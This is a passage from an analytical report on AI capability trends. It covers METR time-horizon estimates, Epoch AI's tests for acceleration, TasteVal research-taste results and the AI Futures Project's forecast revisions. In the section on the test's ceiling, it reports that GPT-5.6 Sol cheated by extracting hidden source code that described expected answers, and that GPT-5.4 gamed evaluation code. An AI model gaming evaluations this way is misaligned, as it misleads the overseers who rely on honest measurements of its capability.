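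METR also tried curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and curves that assume no particular formula. Across the reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, which suggests that the test has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

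About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving these out changes the 50% horizon by at most 5% to 10% for most models, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, or almost five hours. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

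The drop from 12 hours to 5.3 hours is a little over one halving, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR notes that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside its published intervals, which are wide.

### Uncertain human times

The human times are estimates too. METR found that 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of about four. This matters most for the test's 31 longest tasks, only 5 of which people had completed under timed conditions. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which makes the strongest AI models look better than they are.

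To estimate the size of this bias, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave the 7.6 hours in the table. METR puts little weight on the exact number and cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

Errors in human times affect the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. If every task really took half as long, all horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as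 large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a similar concern about long tasks without measured times, according to METR. If METR had overestimated the lengths of long tasks enough to double the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and its other estimates were right, the seven-model doubling time would be about 154 days instead of 138.

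Even exact human times would be an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with flexible curves, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

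The best AI models crossed that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 may therefore exaggerate how fast underlying ability grew. But the flat stretch cannot explain all of the fast growth, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both above it.

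### Four growth shapes with different forecasts

Forecasters also have to choose a curve to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replaced METR's two steps with a single Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and AI ability follows a chosen curve over time. It compared four curves: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off.

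All four fitted the results on the new test about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points. The forecasts for a 50% horizon did not agree nearly as well (95% intervals in brackets):

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
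| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line's doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1) is practically the same as METR's 131 days, but the line reaches a one-month time horizon later than METR's rate since 2023 implies. A different definition of a month would explain the delay, since the dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours better than METR's 167 working hours.

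Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is correct. A forecaster who does not know which curve is correct needs a range that covers several rows, and has to weight those rows mostly by prior belief. The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the date its author had initially assumed.

METR staff replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. They expected exponential growth, or a slightly faster power law, to fit the whole period best. The post's author then refitted the four curves to all the data and found that their scores were within about three points of each other. The older AI models added a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well.

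The post also originally argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because they described tasks of average difficulty for their length and ignored the unusually hard ones. For a recent AI model, the post's method gave an 80% horizon of 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 5 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR staff answered that they fit their curve to all tasks of each length, so the hard ones already lower it. The author accepted that METR's method does not describe tasks of average difficulty.

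A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had mixed rough estimates of human times with measured ones and so exaggerated how much difficulty varies. None of this changes the doubling time, but an 80% horizon that could be 5, 42 or over 80 minutes is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate to an AI model.

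### The ceiling of the test

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even the enlarged test had few tasks that the best AI models could not do. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In August its page still had no time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

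Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
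| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 131 days per doubling, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

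The three horizons differ so much partly because the test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which would distinguish them more clearly. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons would imply success on 36%, 63% and 79% of 30-hour tasks. Only 31 tasks in the test take people eight hours or more, so a few more successes among them could move the estimate from 71 hours to 270.

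The scoring rule had already affected the estimate for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, gives a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. A trend that mixes scoring rules could therefore show the time horizon doubling between two equally capable models.

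### The November 2026 update

METR published its next results on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

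That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the January estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It does not show that progress has slowed down or sped up, because the tasks have changed again and the second-hand reports do not say which AI models or years the new rate covers. Separating changes in progress from changes in measurement would require horizons for the same AI models on both the old and new tests, as in January.

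The open-ended tasks also gave weaker results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With the same method, METR had already found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If METR combined such tasks with software tasks in one horizon, the trend would depend on the proportion of each, even if the AI models stayed the same.

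## Tests for whether AI progress sped up after 2024

METR's doubling times are shorter when the estimation window starts in 2024 than when it starts in 2019. Progress may have sped up, but a short window can also give a fast rate by chance. Epoch AI tested for a speed-up by checking which curves best predicted later AI models, and found one on three of four measures. Another benchmark, published in October 2026, appears to show a much sharper speed-up from December 2025.

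### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI used four measures of capability in its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the January 2026 test. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

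It fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the formulas, y is the capability score and t the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | a + b·t, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
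| Bent line | Straight, or with one break if the BIC favours it | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at t₀ |

A burst of releases can look like faster progress even if each model is only slightly better than the last. Epoch AI therefore prepared four versions of the data: only models that set a record when they came out; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and daily values interpolated between consecutive records. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

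Epoch AI scored the curves with an expanding-window test. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. It compared the curves again after dropping each observation in turn. For daily values, it dropped a tenth of the data at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers, so in a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve qualifies if dropping one model puts it ahead. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

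### Faster progress on three measures

The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up rather than a single straight-line trend. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

Several of the steadily accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. As with METR's data, curves that fit about equally well can produce very different long-term forecasts.

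The split also relies on hindsight. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 had no such models to fit and no reason to divide the data this way. The result gives more support to the claim that a separate line predicts later reasoning models than to the claim that anyone could have forecast the jump.

Scores on WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The test could also easily have missed a change, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

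The three measures that showed faster progress consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, which suit reinforcement learning and have been a focus of developers' efforts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three results are also not independent, because the measures cover many of the same AI models and both the ECI and the mathematics index include the FrontierMath benchmark.

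The cause is uncertain too. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute when answering. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the trend alone cannot show which mattered most.

### Two dates for the break in the ECI

Epoch AI has dated the speed-up in the ECI twice. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it in April 2024, and Epoch AI later put it in September 2024:

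| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | December 2021 to November 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Curve | One continuous line with a bend | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Break | 8 April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Slower slope, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster slope, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed the frontier improving by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

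Much of the difference between the dates comes from whether the fitted line is allowed to jump. In the later analysis, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on 12 September 2024. A continuous line has to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores. The two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A continuous fit could therefore put the break well before September even if nothing changed until o1 came out.

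The April date is also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

One misdated score probably moved the estimated break date slightly. The earlier data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, while the later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Refitting the 17 records with this correction moves the best-fitting break from early April to mid-May.

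The evidence for any bend rests on those 17 records. Adding a bend cut the sum of squared errors by about 42%, more than the roughly 28% needed to improve the BIC for a series of this length. The bent line had a better BIC than the straight line in about 80% of bootstrap samples. This is reasonable support for a speed-up, but Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, and the BIC counts the date as only one extra parameter.

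### GPT-4's effect on the slower slope

The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, the first of the ten record-setting models in the non-reasoning line. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record, from Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the slope for non-reasoning models rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the ratio between the two slopes falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

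GPT-4 belongs in the data because it was a general-purpose language model and the best available for most of a year. But because of its effect on the slope, "6 points a year" combines a long pause with the faster progress that followed. Non-reasoning models gained about 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, so part of the speed-up came before reasoning models or happened separately from them, which fits the April date better than the September one.

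The break now makes little difference to forecasts. A single straight line through all 18 records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) rises 13.6 points a year, while the reasoning line rises 14.2. Three years later, the two forecasts differ by about 2.5 points, or roughly two months of progress. The single line is almost as steep because most of the records are recent and the 2024 jump raises its slope.

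Recognising the change would have mattered far more at the time. In late June 2024, a straight line through the five records since GPT-4 rose only 2.3 points a year and would have predicted a score of about 133 for June 2026, when the actual record was 162.5.

The scores also change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. For example, when a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI now uses the corrected score in place of the original. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data behind the April date, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. Changes of one or two points have little effect on a slope measured over several years, but they can create or remove an apparent break in the latest few months.

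### An apparent break at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to start another, faster trend. Anthropic measured it on an internal version of the ECI, which its *System Card* (2026) distinguishes from Epoch AI's public index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope on this index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year after a break at Claude Opus 4.5.

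That estimate relied mainly on the newest model. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figures for a trend line fitted to its earlier models. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later the same month, was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model and set no record, so its score neither supports nor disproves a speed-up.

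Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argued that a single model should hardly change the best estimate of a trend. He thought Mythos Preview's result was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. Outside estimates that converted the model's score to Epoch AI's scale put it close to the trend for all developers.

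Later models on the public index do not show a new break. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and Epoch AI's line for reasoning models passes through 162.0 on the model's release date.

### TasteVal and research skill

A broad index could miss a speed-up in one important skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experimental research taste, meaning how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Better taste could speed up AI research, so some forecasts depend heavily on how fast taste improves.

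Each model worked on eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The model described experiments, and the same coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code each time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

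The main result is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Very weak models never reach the expert's first score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with GPT-4 and converted the result to the human scale. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only the final scores, on a scale where a simple baseline solution is 0 and the best expert is 1.

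The two measures give very different pictures of recent progress:

| Measure | Doubling time (95% interval) | Evidence of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, before December 2025 | 14.0 months (6.6–54) | p < 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) | |
| Performance multiplier, whole period | 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) | p = 0.12 |

From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. Both can be true if scores improve slowly late in an attempt, because a slightly better result can then be worth many hours of the expert's compute. So whether research taste appears to have sped up depends largely on the measure. The compute multiplier is more relevant to forecasts in which compute for experiments is scarce, but a doubling every three months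 does not mean that models' results became twice as good.

### The sup-F test

Searching a short series for a break will often turn one up by chance, so Jaffe and Sherburn used a sup-F test. For each possible break date, they fitted one straight line to all the models and separate lines to the models before and after the date. They then calculated

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2) / (RSS₂/(n − 4))

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, RSS₂ is the sum for the two lines together, and n is the number of models. F is large when splitting the data removes much of the error. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated F for a split at every release date with at least three models on each side. The highest F, called the sup-F statistic, was 26.5 for the compute multiplier, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

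The highest of many F values is usually larger than one calculated at a single date. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore created 3,000 artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn errors to the single straight line, then repeated the whole search on each. The p-value is the share of these series whose highest F was at least as large as the highest F in the real data.

The highest F for the performance multiplier was 7.2. With 17 models and a break date fixed in advance, that would give a p-value of about 0.008, which most analysts would call strong evidence of a break. Correcting for the search over break dates raised the p-value to 0.12, so about one in eight series without a break would produce an F at least that large.

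The break in the compute multiplier passes this test easily, but the test assumes that the errors around the line are independent. If capability instead follows a random walk, a series with constant drift can easily look bent and the p-value is too low. All the models also faced the same eight problems, and their results often vary by orders of magnitude from one problem to another. Rejecting a single straight line does not prove that there was a sudden break, because a straight line would also fit a smooth acceleration badly.

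### Choosing the date widens the interval

Jaffe and Sherburn included uncertainty about the break date in their interval for the recent doubling time. They resampled the problems and attempts 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The break was at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. In most of the rest, it was at another nearby release.

The choice of break point determines which models are used to estimate the recent slope. A later break shortens the window and makes the estimate less precise. Starting the window at GPT-5.4 also tends to make growth look faster, because its compute multiplier was lower than GPT-5.2's.

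Fixing the break at 11 December 2025 in every sample narrowed the interval for the doubling time from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months, mostly at the fast end. Over one year, the wider interval corresponds to growth of 5x to 130x, and the narrower one to 6x to 37x. An analyst who picked the date from the data but then treated it as known would seriously underestimate the chance of very fast growth.

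In other checks, which changed the reference models or the fitted curve, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Leaving out the two newest models gave 3.0 months, and 82% of the samples still showed a break, compared with at least 91% in every other check. The result therefore does not depend on a single recent model, unlike the apparent break at Mythos Preview. The estimate still covers less than a year, or about three doublings.

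### The effect on the AI Futures model

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development. One input is the rise in general capability needed to double research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had set this at about 8 ECI points. TasteVal's estimates were 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and 4.6 points since.

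Over 10,000 simulations, the change had a large effect:

| Result | Kokotajlo's value | TasteVal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of artificial superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent rate will continue, that it also applies to research on far more chips, and that skills TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing which problems to study, improve equally fast.

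The first assumption may not hold. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions, and it labelled none as having a newly invented component. The solutions mostly tuned or combined known methods, and progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. The problems also provide fast, reliable scores, like the programming and mathematics tasks on which Epoch AI found a speed-up. Hiding the scoring method from two models roughly halved their compute multipliers, although this test used only four problems and the drops were not statistically significant.

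The estimate is also too uncertain to rule out Kokotajlo's original value of 8 ECI points per doubling, because the 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. At the upper end, research taste would improve slightly more slowly than he assumed, and superintelligence would arrive no earlier than in his version of the model.

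## How often forecasters revise and how far they move

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years. The group revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026.

Its main milestone for most of that period was the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each give a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived:

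| Revision | Main change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | New model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Two new forecasting methods | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | 2027, for a stronger milestone | 2027, for a stronger milestone |

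The December revision came from a new model rather than new measurements. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but Lifland had not fully trusted it and his own median was 2030, so he had less far to move.

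### Data and judgement in the April revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two main changes to the inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, citing METR's new test, results for newly evaluated models and further analysis of the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

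A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate and a year of work is 2,000 hours, it reaches Kokotajlo's requirement on these dates:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | October 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | March 2030 |
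| 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | September 2029 |

The faster doubling time, which is based mostly on data, brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement for the milestone, which is a personal judgement, brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's published dates are earlier than this calculation gives because his model also includes AI speeding up its own development.

Some of the data-driven part of the revision may also reflect a change in measurement, since METR's new test had by itself shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their own estimate.

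Forecasts can also change without new data. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After more thought, they moved to slightly longer timelines and said their views were not very stable on reflection.

### New methods in August

By August, the group had lost some confidence in time horizons as a basis for its forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

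The uplift method, which they prefer, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the date is:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Date when uplift reaches 20x |
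|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The 3.5-month figure also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That is a doubling time of about two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthened it because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend.

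Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, since he chose the inputs for each method. The group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to pick them before looking at the results.

Starting with the August post, the group's forecast dates also assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its members had not previously agreed on this assumption, so even a small difference between the April and August medians may partly reflect this change.

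The forecasters also used their own judgement to adjust the model's results. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought the model was too confident. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%.

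The rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. In August the group dropped the scenario's older predictions about benchmarks and compute from the comparison and began grading AI's effects on public and internal research separately. The result also depends on how the group averages measures that moved at very different speeds. AI's contribution to software research was the furthest behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that contribution was when the scenario began.

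A single speed figure doesn't capture how some predictions failed. In the scenario, China centralised its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspected it had chosen a poor survey question.

The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other authors' medians were as late as the early 2030s. Progress at 75% of the scenario's speed could therefore be faster than most of them had predicted.

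### The unscheduled revision of November

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's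 No Time*.

The group reached its new dates partly by extending recent trends in research taste, staff reports of uplift and the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated. These trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7x figure. Their median date was February 2027, and it moved later when the group also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026.

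The evidence behind this large revision is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that forecasters moved too far. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, which METR had not ruled out as an important cause. In a model he cites, doubling that compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress by 1.24x.

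He also doubts the staff polls, in which reported uplift reached 12x. By his calculation, even a 7x uplift would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of only 1.3x. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the figure excludes any uplift GPT-5.2 already provided.

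Data from other companies also suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would imply. By contrast, *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster internal progress.

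### Expert panels, surveys and Metaculus

Other groups of forecasters also underestimated recent progress. By May 2026, the best 80% time horizon had nearly reached the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel for the end of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

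Some median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later in the same months that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved earlier. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Each question has its own criteria, and the second, harder one includes robotics, so faster progress in coding would not necessarily move both dates earlier.

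Surveys of researchers have moved much further, but over a longer period. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the medians from four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, which asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

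The median forecast hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 12 years earlier in a single year. Changing the wording of the question moves the median more than any of these revisions did. When the 2024 survey asked when AI could automate every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than with the other wording.

### A precision-weighted update

A standard way to decide how far to move is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If b₁ is the old growth rate, b₂ the new one, and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors, the combined rate is

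b = (b₁/s₁² + b₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double every seven months, or grow 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with a standard error of 0.12. New data suggest a doubling time of four months, or 0.90 OOM a year, with a standard error of 0.20. The precisions (one over the standard error squared) are 69 and 25, so the new estimate gets 26% of the weight. The combined rate is 0.62 OOM a year, a doubling time of 5.8 months, with a standard error of 0.10.

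Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. From there, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in October 2028 at the old rate, April 2028 at the combined rate and July 2027 at the new rate. The forecaster should therefore make the date six months earlier, rather than the fifteen months implied by the new rate alone.

The formula assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. A trend since 2019 and a trend since 2024 share many AI models, so combining them with the formula counts the recent models twice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weight on the new estimate falls to 18% and the doubling time is 6.1 months. At a correlation of 0.6, the new estimate should get no weight.

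The formula also assumes that the true growth rate has not changed. A forecaster who thinks it may have drifted since the older data were collected should assign the old estimate a larger error. Adding a drift with a standard deviation of 0.20 OOM a year raises the weight on the new estimate to 58% and shortens the doubling time to 4.9 months. The two rates differ by 1.6 standard errors, too little to show whether the trend has changed.

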